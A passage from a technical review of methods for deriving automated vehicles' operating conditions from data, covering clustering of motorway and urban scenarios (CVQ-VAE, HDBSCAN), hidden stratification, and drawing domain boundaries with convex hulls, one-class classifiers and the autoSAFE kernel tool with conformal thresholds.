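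The compression also discards information, and the analyst does not directly choose what. When van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech, the reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation. In traffic, the reconstruction error treats a one-metre error in the position of a distant lorry the same as one in the gap to the car ahead. Neumeier and colleagues therefore added a classifier that predicts from the selected entry whether the vehicle of interest will keep its lane, move left or move right. The classifier's errors add a fourth term to the loss, which encourages the network to put scenarios with different outcomes in different categories.

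### Dead codebook entries

A VQ-VAE may use only a small part of its codebook, a problem known as codebook collapse. In *Online Clustered Codebook*, Zheng and Vedaldi (2023) trained one on CIFAR10, a set of small images, and it used 9.96 per cent of its entries. The loss adjusts only the selected entries, so an entry that is never nearest to any record does not move. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) explains that even well-placed entries can fall out of use because the encoder's outputs move as it changes during training, and entries that are not selected in the meantime do not move with them. *NSVQ* (2026) reports a supporting experiment in which training started from a fully trained autoencoder and a codebook placed by k-means, and the share of entries in use still fell as training went on.

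Zheng and Vedaldi revive dead entries in a variant called the clustering VQ-VAE, or CVQ-VAE. It keeps a running average N of the share of records that select each entry. After each batch of training data, it moves the entry towards an "anchor", an encoder output taken from that batch:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × anchor, where α = exp(−N·K·10/(1 − γ) − ε)

K is the number of entries, γ sets how slowly the running average changes, and ε is a small constant. With the default γ = 0.99, the factor 10/(1 − γ) is 1,000. An unused entry has N = 0, so α is almost 1 and the anchor replaces the entry. An entry with an average share of the records has N = 1/K, so α is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the entry doesn't move. For an entry with a thousandth of the average share, α is about 0.37. On CIFAR10 this method brought all the entries into use.

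Using more of the codebook helps compression, because more distinct entries allow more accurate reconstructions. It is weaker evidence about types of condition, because the method moves idle entries to wherever there are records and can therefore fill 64 categories whether the traffic has 64 natural types, 12 or none.

### Motorway scenarios in 64 to 256 categories

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the CVQ-VAE to highD, a public dataset of German motorway traffic. According to *The highD Dataset* (2018), a drone filmed stretches of about 420 metres at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. The 16.5 hours of video show 110,000 vehicles, which were visible for a median of 13.6 seconds. Software extracted their paths with an average error of a few centimetres. Drivers could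 not notice the drone, so they behaved normally.

The drone that recorded highD flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so no category derived from highD can represent rain or night. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that highD contains mainly faster traffic, so traffic jams are also scarce.

Roßberg and colleagues used 9,841 scenarios for training and 4,217 for testing, each lasting three seconds and including up to nine vehicles. They balanced the data so that about a third of the scenarios came before a lane change to the left, a third before a change to the right and a third before neither. Lane changes are much rarer in the full dataset, at about one for every ten vehicles. The share of scenarios in a category therefore doesn't estimate how often that category occurs on the road.

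The paper measures a category's purity by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of the three manoeuvres. Entropy is 0 if all the scenarios in a category lead to the same manoeuvre and 1.585 if they divide equally among the three. The table includes the earlier VQ-VAE from Neumeier and colleagues. The accuracy column shows the average result for the three manoeuvres on the test data.

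| Network | Entries used | Entropy, training | Entropy, test | Reconstruction loss, training | Reconstruction loss, test | Manoeuvre accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE (2024) | 49 of 60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| CVQ-VAE | 64 of 64 | 0.042 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 4.40 | 86% |
| CVQ-VAE | 128 of 128 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 3.50 | 86% |
| CVQ-VAE | 253 of 256 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 2.70 | 87% |

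The CVQ-VAE clearly solved the problem of unused entries at codebook sizes of 64 and 128. At 256, a few entries stayed unused, and Roßberg and colleagues found that the unused share grew further with larger codebooks. They do not know the exact reason. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) describes some empty cells as inevitable when ordinary methods divide the space very finely.

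The categories are less convincing. Their entropy is 0.004 on the training data, which corresponds to a category where about 3 scenarios in 10,000 lead to a different manoeuvre from the rest, and 0.35 on the test data, which corresponds to about 7 in 100. Reconstruction losses are also more than ten times higher on the test data. Both gaps suggest that the network fitted its training scenarios closely and learned less about traffic in general. With 64 entries, it produced less pure categories on test data than the older network did with 49. Roßberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller weight they gave the classifier.

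The lower test entropy at 256 entries is also hard to interpret. The 4,217 test scenarios are split among 253 categories, or about 17 in each, and small groups tend to look pure by chance. With one scenario per category, the entropy would be zero. The paper defines pᵢ as the classifier's predicted probability rather than the share of drivers who made each manoeuvre, so a confident but wrong classifier could score well. Accuracy is a better guide, and it hardly changed between 64 and 256 entries.

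### Adding knowledge about behaviour

Three-second windows can start at any point in a manoeuvre. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) instead start a new scenario when the "ego" vehicle, whose viewpoint they take, changes its behaviour. The scenario continues if the ego vehicle follows the same car while others overtake, but a new one begins if another car cuts in and the ego vehicle has to brake.

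The researchers detect these changes with rules. For example, an acceleration counts as a change if it exceeds a low threshold for four seconds or a higher one for one second. They labelled the behaviour of 100 vehicles by hand and found 119 changes. The rules detected 109 of them and raised 38 false alarms. The researchers also tried dividing the recordings by clustering short snippets with a CVQ-VAE and marking a change wherever the category switched, but this detected only 86 changes and raised 199 false alarms.

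The researchers took 16,768 scenarios in which the ego vehicle goes from keeping its lane to changing lanes, and divided them into 64 categories. They trained one network on the vehicles' movements alone. They trained a second to also predict, from the selected codebook entry, which of ten classes of behaviour change had occurred and how strongly each surrounding vehicle influenced the ego vehicle at each moment. The influence scores came from a model that treats vehicles as repelling one another, with a stronger effect in the direction of travel.

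Without this knowledge, the average entropy was 3.014 out of a possible 3.322, about as mixed as a category with eight equally common behaviours. With it, the entropy fell to 1.243, about as mixed as a category with two or three. Some improvement was to be expected, because the added loss term trains the network to separate exactly these classes. The results also come from the training data, and the 2025 study showed how far such results can differ from those on new data.

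In a second, more informative test, the researchers added a distant car to 50 scenarios. The car travelled at constant speed and had no effect on the ego vehicle, so an analyst would want each scenario to stay in the same category. The network with the added knowledge kept 56.8 per cent of the scenarios in their original category, compared with 6.8 per cent for the network without it. Applying k-means to the better network's encoder outputs gave 18.2 per cent, so most of the gain depended on building the knowledge into the codebook.

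Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the dataset was not varied enough for reliable grouping without expert knowledge. More data might help, but the loss function is probably also part of the problem. Because the network is trained to reconstruct the movements of every vehicle, changing the category when another vehicle appears can lower the loss. Even the better network put more than four in ten scenarios into a different category because of an irrelevant car, so its categories are still unreliable for individual scenarios.

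### Graphs of traffic scenes

Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs*, use graphs to include the relations between vehicles in the records. Nodes represent stretches of road and objects such as cars and pedestrians. Edges between nodes represent relations such as "behind", "same lane" or "must yield", and further edges link each object to itself at earlier moments. The method does not require a fixed number of vehicles or length of time.

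A neural network, trained without labels, turns each graph into 128 numbers. Training uses two altered copies of each graph, with some edges and attributes deleted and noise added to others. The network learns to predict the numbers for one copy from those for the other. A contrastive network, trained for comparison, learns to give two copies of the same graph similar numbers and different graphs dissimilar ones.

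The researchers grouped the network outputs for 25,000 scenarios from the Boston part of nuPlan, a dataset of urban driving. They used HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN that can handle groups of different densities. Its main setting is the smallest number of records that may form a group. With a minimum of 5, HDBSCAN found 1,724 groups in the first network's output and left 36.9 per cent of the scenarios ungrouped. With a minimum of 25, it found 74 groups and left 71.4 per cent ungrouped.

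Mütsch and colleagues interpret the scenarios left out as "normal" driving that blends several types. If that is right, most of the noise in this dataset is ordinary driving, and a list of the 74 groups would omit most of the driving. The scenarios left out could also include rare, dangerous ones, because a condition that occurs only four times cannot form a group when the minimum group size is 25.

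In the samples the researchers looked at, many groups showed a clear manoeuvre, such as turning left or stopping at a traffic light, but others had no obvious common feature. With a minimum of 25, only 44 per cent of the grouped scenarios had their group's most common label. This percentage excludes the 71.4 per cent of scenarios that were not placed in a group.

### The number of groups

Mütsch and colleagues acknowledge that no minimum group size is objectively right. They chose 25 because it produced about 69 groups, the number of label combinations in their data. This is reasonable for comparing groups with labels, but it doesn't help an analyst who turned to clustering because the existing labels were inadequate.

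The sum of squares in k-means cannot determine the number of groups, k, because the lowest possible sum never rises as k increases. If every record has its own group, the sum is zero. Purity and reconstruction loss have a similar bias towards more groups.

The silhouette score is meant to correct for this. It compares each record's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the study by Mütsch and colleagues, the main network scored higher with a minimum group size of 5 than with 25 (0.578 and 0.375), while the contrastive network scored higher with 25 (0.584) than with 5 (0.530). Which grouping scored higher therefore depended on how the network represented the same scenarios.

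For Gaussian mixtures, analysts often choose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N, where L is the likelihood of the data under the model, p the number of adjustable parameters and N the number of records. Lower values are better, so an extra group is worth adding only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. With two variables, each extra group adds six parameters. If splitting a group raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 per record, then with 1,000 records the first term falls by 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 and the second rises by 6 × ln 1,000 ≈ 41, so the BIC is better without the split. With 10,000 records, the first term falls by 200 and the second rises by about 55, so the split improves the BIC. The number of types identified for a fleet could therefore grow each year as records accumulate, even if the vehicles keep driving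 on the same roads.

Another approach is to test whether more categories help with a task. Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, trained a model to predict a vehicle's path over the next five seconds. The part that generates the path receives only the scenario's category. Going from 30 categories to 256 reduced the average error on the highD dataset only from 1.42 to 1.37 metres. With more categories, many held too few scenarios for the model to learn what usually follows. The best competing model had an error of 0.72 metres. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that even 256 categories leave out much of what matters for predicting the path.

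This may not mean that 30 categories are enough, because small groups barely affect an average. If a finer category cut the error from 5 metres to 3 for 2 per cent of scenarios, the overall average would fall by only 0.04 metres. Roßberg and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that no reliable measure of the best number of categories exists. They also point out that more categories require more data before an analyst can call the collection complete.

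### A dangerous minority inside a common type

Using too few groups can hide the conditions that a safety engineer most needs to find. For example, an engineer might name a group of 10,000 windows from the lane camera's log "motorway, dry, daylight", even though low sun shines straight into the lens in 200 of them.

| Condition | Windows | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 9,800 | 10 | 0.1% |
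| Low sun ahead | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Whole group | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

If another group, "motorway, dusk", has a failure rate of 1 per cent, the engineer will probably work on dusk first. Tests could also easily miss the problem. If the engineer picks 20 windows at random to represent the daylight group, the chance that none of them has low sun is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

Running k-means with one more group may not separate out a rare condition. Splitting a group into parts of n₁ and n₂ records whose centres are a distance d apart reduces the sum of squares by n₁n₂d²/(n₁ + n₂). Suppose a group of 10,000 records includes 200 low-sun windows, which differ from the rest by 0.5 on a normalised glare scale. Separating them reduces the sum by 196 × 0.5² = 49. If speeds are spread evenly over 0.4 of the normalised speed scale, splitting the group into faster and slower halves reduces it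 by 2,500 × 0.2² = 100. k-means would therefore split the group by speed, even if speed made no difference to the camera.

Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. Although clustering can hide such subsets, simple clustering helped to find some of them.

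The remedy depends on why a system fails on the subset. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes subsets that are inherently hard from subsets that are merely rare, and training for good average performance tends to neglect the rare ones. If low sun is rare in the camera's training data, giving those images more weight in training may solve the problem. If the image saturates and the lane markings disappear, more training will not recover them, and the maker may have to exclude low sun from the system's operating conditions.

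### When a cluster is a real type of condition

A cluster that represents a real type of condition should stay about the same under changes that don't matter, such as a different random starting point, a different sample of records or an irrelevant car in the distance. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages its results over several random starts because the subgroups it discovers vary between them. But a stable cluster isn't necessarily a real type, since k-means with k = 1 always puts every record in the same group. A cluster in highD could also be stable because its scenarios come from one of the six sites, with a particular speed limit and number of lanes.

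Experts can check whether a cluster means anything by looking at samples from it, as Mütsch and colleagues did. They may find that the cluster only reflects how people made the records. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) used k-means to divide crash records into 20 groups, based on 14 templates for the type of scenario and six numbers that summarised each written account. One group consisted of records that lacked relevant information. Setting these aside was useful, but they are a type of report rather than a type of crash. Experts can also misjudge a cluster, because people are good at finding a plausible name for a mixed group and may dismiss a group whose common feature they cannot see.

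For safety, the most direct test of a cluster is whether the system performs differently in it. Low sun passes this test for the lane camera, even if it is too rare for most algorithms to separate. But the result applies only to the system tested. A car that finds the lane with radar and a map may not need a category for low sun, and a new version of the camera may need different categories from the old one.

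It seems best to use stability to discard clusters, performance to decide which of the rest to split, and expert judgement to turn the results into measurable conditions. But performance becomes harder to judge as the clusters get smaller. If a system passes all 17 test scenarios in a category, its failure rate there could still be as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can use fine categories to decide where to collect more data long before those categories contain enough records to show that a condition is safe.

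## Drawing a boundary around the recorded conditions

A region classifies every condition as inside or outside the domain, including conditions that nobody has recorded. An engineer could use it to check a planned test, or to decide when a system should switch itself off. The classification can be wrong in two ways. False inclusion counts a condition as inside the domain when it is outside, and the lane camera would then keep running in conditions its maker never approved. False exclusion is the reverse, and the camera would hand control back to the driver unnecessarily. Moving a boundary usually reduces one error and increases the other. A more flexible boundary can reduce both, but it needs more data and is harder to check.

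### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest region gives each variable a range, from its smallest recorded value to its largest. Anyone can read and question such a description, but it ignores relations between variables. In the earlier example of two variables whose sum cannot exceed 2, the ranges describe a square, although the domain is only a triangle. Ranges are also sensitive to errors. If the highest true speed in the lane camera's log is 130 km/h, a single faulty reading of 255 km/h nearly doubles the upper limit.

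A convex hull is tighter, being the smallest region that contains every record and the straight line between any two of its points. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the records. The triangular domain has no dents or holes, so the hull of a large log from it would come close to the triangle without anyone stating the relation.

Suppose instead that a patrol boat circles a reef, always between 1 and 4 kilometres from its centre. If x₁ and x₂ are the boat's distances east and north of the centre, the domain is a ring:

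1 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 16

The log contains positions 2 kilometres east of the centre, (2, 0), and 2 kilometres west, (−2, 0). The hull must therefore contain the point halfway between them, (0, 0), the middle of the reef. More records cannot correct this, because adding a record never shrinks a hull. The hole covers a sixteenth of the disc that the hull approaches, so a measure based on area would show only a small error.

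With many variables, hulls tend to make the opposite error and exclude ordinary conditions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested how often new images fall inside the hull of about a million training images from the same collection, ImageNet. They converted each image to an embedding of 512 numbers and used a random subset of those numbers. The hull contained 90 per cent of the new images with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. With 30 numbers, nearly all the new images were therefore false exclusions, although nothing about them was unusual.

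Balestriero and colleagues show that the number of records needed to keep new records from falling outside the convex hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. A variable that is a fixed sum of other variables therefore doesn't increase the number needed. A hull of four or five measured variables may still be usable, but one drawn in an embedding would exclude almost every new record.

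### One-class classifiers and density estimates

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of each class, but a log may contain few or no examples of conditions outside the domain. A one-class classifier learns only from records inside the domain. It gives every condition a score and accepts those that score above a threshold. *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor* (2026) distinguishes methods that compute a boundary, a distance or a probability.

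A distance method can be as simple as measuring how far a new condition is from its fifth-nearest record. The best-known boundary method is the one-class support vector machine. It maps each record xᵢ to a point φ(xᵢ) in a space with many more dimensions, then looks for a flat surface that separates these points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. In the form given in *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025), training minimises

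½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w is the direction of the surface, ρ its offset, n the number of records and ξᵢ the amount by which record i falls on the wrong side. The analyst chooses ν, which limits the share of records left outside. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 records, at most about 50 fall outside. A flat surface in the larger space can correspond to a curved boundary in the original space, with holes and separate parts.

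Probability methods estimate how densely the records fill each part of the space. The Gaussian mixtures used for grouping do this with a few broad bell shapes, and kernel density estimation (KDE) does it with a small bell at every record. The analyst then keeps the densest part. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this part the density level set and defines it as the smallest region above some density that holds at least a chosen share of the probability. For one variable with a standard normal distribution and a share of 95 per cent, the region runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

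This definition can exclude rare conditions. In the group of 10,000 windows from the lane camera's log, only 200 had low sun ahead. If these are thinly spread and far from the others, a region that contains 95 per cent of the probability can leave out all of them.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* also explains why the boundary methods can work with fewer records. A full density contains the level sets for every possible share, whereas a one-class method usually estimates just one level set. Both KDE and the one-class support vector machine implicitly assume that outside conditions are spread evenly over the space. This seems doubtful for an ODD, because a vehicle usually leaves its domain gradually, for example as fog thickens. The outside conditions it meets are therefore likely to lie close to the boundary, where small errors in placing the boundary matter most.

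### A kernel at every record

Christensen and colleagues also place a bell-shaped function, or kernel, at every record, but they combine the kernels differently from KDE. Their open-source tool, autoSAFE, takes records already labelled as inside the domain and, if available, others labelled as outside. It first sets aside a random sample of the inside records to choose the threshold later.

The tool then removes duplicates. It divides the space into cells as wide as the sensors' resolution and keeps one record from each occupied cell, the one nearest to the cell's average. Each remaining record i gives a new condition x a local affinity:

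αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ)

The sum runs over the variables k, and σᵢₖ is the square of the kernel's width in variable k. The local affinity is 1 at the record itself, 0.61 at a distance of one width, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three. The combined affinity is

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

For example, if two records give a condition local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined affinity is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so the result stays between 0 and 1, but the affinity is not a probability. A high value means that there are records nearby, and those recorded conditions may be unsafe.

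Duplicate records also raise the combined affinity under this formula. A single record might give some condition a local affinity of only 0.1, but if a ship in harbour logs that record twenty times, the combined affinity rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Duplicates also reduce the distances between neighbouring records, which the tool uses to calculate the kernel widths. In one of the researchers' tests, duplicates reduced the overlap with the region built without them to 0.685, and merging them raised it to 0.936. (As before, overlap is a share of the area the two regions cover together.) Merging depends on knowing the resolution, because cells that are too wide combine different conditions.

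### Kernel widths

Kernels that are too narrow leave gaps between neighbouring records, and kernels that are too wide extend far beyond the domain. autoSAFE therefore measures the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour and takes the median, d̃, as the typical gap. With N records, a kernel can be at most √(ln N) typical gaps wide, or 2.63 gaps for 1,000 records. The squared width is approximately

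σᵢₖ ≈ (ln N) · d̃² · exp(−dᵢₖ/d̃)

where dᵢₖ is the distance in variable k between record i and its nearest neighbour. (The full formula adds a very small minimum.) A record with a neighbour one typical gap away gets a width of 1.59 gaps, and a record whose nearest neighbour is four gaps away gets only 0.36. If two such isolated records lie four gaps apart with nothing else nearby, the point halfway between them has an affinity of about 3 in 10 million. The region therefore includes a small island around each record and excludes the space between.

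Christensen and colleagues prove that, as the number of records grows, the volume where the derived and true regions differ shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the records are independent and evenly distributed over the domain. In a two-dimensional test that met these assumptions, the derived region extended at most 0.10 beyond the true boundary once there were 10,000 records. With fixed kernel widths, that distance grew with the number of records, from 1.03 to 3.43. Operational logs meet neither assumption, because consecutive records resemble each other and some conditions are far more common than others.

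### Known outside conditions

If the log includes conditions labelled as outside, autoSAFE shrinks the kernels around them until the affinity at every such condition is below a chosen bound. At each step, it finds the outside condition with the highest affinity, picks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and multiplies the kernel's squared widths by a factor c below 1.

Suppose the condition with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 turns out to be outside, the bound is 0.3 and c is 0.5. Halving the squared widths squares the local affinity, so the steps are:

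| Step | First kernel | Second kernel | Combined affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Shrink the first | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Shrink the second | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Shrink the first | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Shrink the second | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends. They ran it in 72 configurations on two synthetic domains, and it met the bound every time. The procedure removed at most 5 per cent of the inside test points that the region had already accepted. The bound applies only at the labelled points, so the region can still contain an unsafe condition that nobody has recorded and labelled.

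### What a conformal threshold guarantees

The last step is to choose the affinity at which a condition counts as inside. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that one-class classifiers do not by themselves limit the error rate. Conformal calibration limits the rate of one kind of error by using records that were left out when the region was built.

The analyst first decides what share of future inside conditions the region may wrongly exclude. If this budget is ε and there are M held-out records, autoSAFE calculates

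k = ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest affinity among the held-out records. With 99 records and a budget of 10 per cent, k is 10. A future record of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so the chance of false exclusion is at most 10 per cent. A budget of 1 per cent requires at least 99 held-out records, because with fewer k would be zero.

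This argument holds regardless of the domain's shape or how well the kernels fit it, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the future record and the held-out ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. A log that covers only the summer doesn't satisfy this for a vehicle that will run in winter. Choosing the held-out records at random from a continuous log can also make the threshold too high. If a car records its conditions five times a second, a held-out record usually has a nearly identical one, taken a fifth of a second earlier, among the records used to build the region. Its affinity will be high, and so will the threshold, which may then exclude far more of a new journey's records than the budget allows. Holding out whole journeys would be a better test of new journeys, although the simple count of records would no longer give the guarantee.

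The limit also applies only to the average over conditions. Low sun accounts for 2 per cent of the windows in the lane camera's daylight group, so a region could exclude all of them and use only a fifth of a 10 per cent limit. The error rate also depends on which records are held out for calibration. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) notes that it can exceed the target for a particular calibration set. With a 10 per cent limit, the actual rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 records and about 0.6 for sets of 2,500.

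Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about false inclusion, because the calculation uses no conditions from outside the domain. A region that accepted every possible condition would meet any limit on false exclusion. Controlling false inclusion requires conditions labelled as outside the domain or knowledge of the domain's true limits. The same calibration works with other scores, such as a density or the distance to the fifth-nearest record, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer autoSAFE to them.

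### Tests on known shapes

Christensen and colleagues compared autoSAFE with six other methods on five synthetic domains, using 1,000 records from each. Four domains are two-dimensional: a square cut by a slanting line, the ring from the patrol boat example, two separate discs, and a banana-shaped band. The fifth has five variables. The researchers scattered 100,000 test points evenly over a box twice as wide as the one containing each domain.

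Precision is the share of accepted points that are truly inside, and recall is the share of inside points that the method accepts. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A method that ranks every inside point above every outside point scores 1.

| Domain | autoSAFE | Kernel density estimate | Gaussian mixture | Distance to fifth-nearest record | One-class support vector machine | Isolation Forest | Convex hull |
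|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut square | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Two discs | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.482 |
| Banana | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.332 |
| Five variables | 0.856 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.632 |

(Isolation Forest splits the space at random and scores a point by how few splits separate it from the records.)

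Both density methods scored slightly higher than autoSAFE on all four two-dimensional domains. The distance to the fifth-nearest record, which takes one line to define, came within 0.002 of autoSAFE on every domain. The support vector machine did about as badly as the hull on the banana-shaped domain, probably because the rule for choosing its settings produced a boundary too smooth for that shape. Better settings might have raised its score considerably.

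Christensen and colleagues emphasise that autoSAFE gives the same result whatever the order of the records and involves no random training. They do not claim that it estimates density better. Its repeatability is an advantage over methods that start from random values, but nearest-neighbour distances and fixed-width KDE share it. autoSAFE's use of known outside conditions is more distinctive, but this table doesn't test it.

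autoSAFE's advantage over the hull is clearer. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its overlap with the true region was 0.855 for the two discs and 0.775 for the banana, compared with 0.488 and 0.338 for the hull. On the ring the two were almost level, at 0.892 for autoSAFE and 0.898 for the hull, because the hole is small and autoSAFE adds a thin fringe around both edges. However, the points that autoSAFE wrongly accepted were on average 0.144 from the true boundary, compared with 0.358 for the hull. In the patrol boat example, with distances in kilometres, autoSAFE would let the boat pass slightly too close to the reef, while the hull would let it onto the middle of the reef.

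Deriving a region from data is most useful when variables depend on each other, but autoSAFE is weaker in these cases. A relation such as "higher speed needs better visibility" produces a slanting boundary, and autoSAFE's kernels can stretch along the axes but not diagonally. In tests on a narrow band with 1,000 records, the overlap was 0.916 when the band lay along an axis, and fell to 0.808 and then 0.744 as the band became steeper. In a trial with 100 records, kernels that can tilt did better on the slanting bands, raising the overlap on the steepest from 0.165 to 0.244. More records also help, so the weakness matters most in small logs.

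### Sparse data in five dimensions

Christensen and colleagues describe their region as conservative where data are sparse. This is true of an isolated record in an otherwise crowded log, because that record's kernel is narrow. But in the five-variable test, with a threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE accepted 86.4 per cent of the points outside the domain, and the overlap between its region and the true one was below 0.03.

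That log was sparse everywhere. A thousand records cover a square densely, but in five dimensions they amount to a grid with only four points along each axis. The kernel widths are multiples of the typical gap between records, so when all the records are far apart, all the kernels are wide. The narrowing only affects records that are more isolated than the others.

The number of kernels that reach a point also rises steeply with the number of variables. Within 2.63 typical gaps of a point there are roughly 2.63² ≈ 7 records in two dimensions and 2.63⁵ ≈ 126 in five. Fifty local affinities of only 0.05 combine to 0.92, so a point well outside the domain can pass a threshold of 0.5 without being close to any record.

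Calibrating the threshold repairs much of this. High affinities occur on both sides of the boundary, but those inside are usually higher still, perhaps 0.9999 compared with 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 cannot separate them, whereas the held-out records show what affinities are normal inside the domain. The researchers tested calibration on the cut square, the ring and the five-variable domain, with between 250 and 2,500 held-out records. For budgets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, the observed rates of false exclusion were 0.6 to 1.1, 4.9 to 5.2 and 9.9 to 10.4 per cent. The calibrated regions also kept out between 93.6 and 99.8 per cent of the outside points. (Because such thresholds are so close to 1, autoSAFE compares values of −ln(1 − α) to avoid rounding errors.)

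The false-inclusion rate in these tests was therefore at most 6.4 per cent, but this was measured for three shapes and is not part of the guarantee. Even a rate this low can mean that most of the accepted points lie outside the domain, because the five-variable domain fills only about 2 per cent of the box from which the original test points came. Of 10,000 points scattered evenly over that box, about 200 would fall inside the domain and 9,800 outside. A region with 10 per cent false exclusion and 6.4 per cent false inclusion would accept about 180 of those inside and about 630 of those outside. A vehicle doesn't encounter conditions scattered evenly over a box, so the proportion wrongly accepted in service could be much lower, but an engineer using the region to select test conditions might well sample the box evenly.

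Calibration also cannot change the ranking of conditions. If an outside point has a higher affinity than an inside one, any threshold that accepts the inside point also accepts the outside one. Narrower kernels improve the ranking. Limiting them to one typical gap instead of 2.63 raised the overlap at a threshold of 0.5 to as much as 0.591. In a separate analysis with 1,000 records, dividing the widths by the square root of the number of variables raised the area under the precision–recall curve for the five-variable domain from 0.850 to 0.906, but with only 100 records it reduced the overlap on the ring from 0.772 to 0.679. The paper leaves the choice of a better rule to future work.

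The term "conservative" is therefore too general. It fits gaps within a dense log but not a log that is thin throughout, which is more likely once the description of the conditions includes a dozen variables. An engineer should at least calibrate the threshold and separately measure false inclusion on cases known to fall outside the operating conditions.

### Simulated aircraft encounters

The largest tests used two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. The vertical system advises climbing or descending, and the horizontal one advises turning. Christensen and colleagues had 622,110 records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one.

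The records almost certainly come from a flight simulator, although the paper describes this as a real-world use case. Its appendix defines the variables and their ranges but doesn't explain how the records were produced, and the main text refers to earlier experiments. In one of these, described in *Advancing the AI-Based Realization of ACAS X Towards Real-World Application*, Christensen, Anilkumar Girija and colleagues (2024) connected both systems to the flight simulator FlightGear and tested them there. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from the same line of experiments and describes the procedure. Software generated random trajectories, beginning about 55 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. About 30 seconds before that moment, an automatic function began to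 carry out the system's advice.

The conditions in these logs depend on how the researchers set up the encounters and on the system itself, because its advice changes the flight path. In the data that Stefani and colleagues analysed, the altitude difference between the aircraft mostly stayed within 500 feet, although the stated range extends to 2,800 feet in each direction. A region derived from such records may reflect how the simulation was run as much as the conditions of flight.

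The researchers tested whether the method could leave out a dangerous part of the domain. They treated all conditions with less than about 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach as outside the domain. They built a region from 20,000 of the remaining records, then tested it on held-out points from the excluded part. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of these points and autoSAFE 4.2 per cent. After the researchers supplied 62,192 records from the excluded part as known outside conditions, autoSAFE changed 235 of the 20,000 kernels and accepted only 0.55 per cent of the points.

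The result shows that kernels follow a gap in the records much better than a hull does. The further improvement is less surprising because the outside records covered the same small part of the space as the test points. A fleet would rarely have tens of thousands of labelled records from the conditions it most needs to avoid, but a simulator could supply them.

In the other test, the researchers built regions from all the records and compared them with the known domains. These domains come from the ranges in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which presents the neural networks behind both systems. For example, the vertical system's domain covers altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet in either direction and times to the closest approach of up to 40 seconds. The researchers generated a million test conditions for each system, half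 drawn evenly from slightly widened ranges and half made by slightly altering the records.

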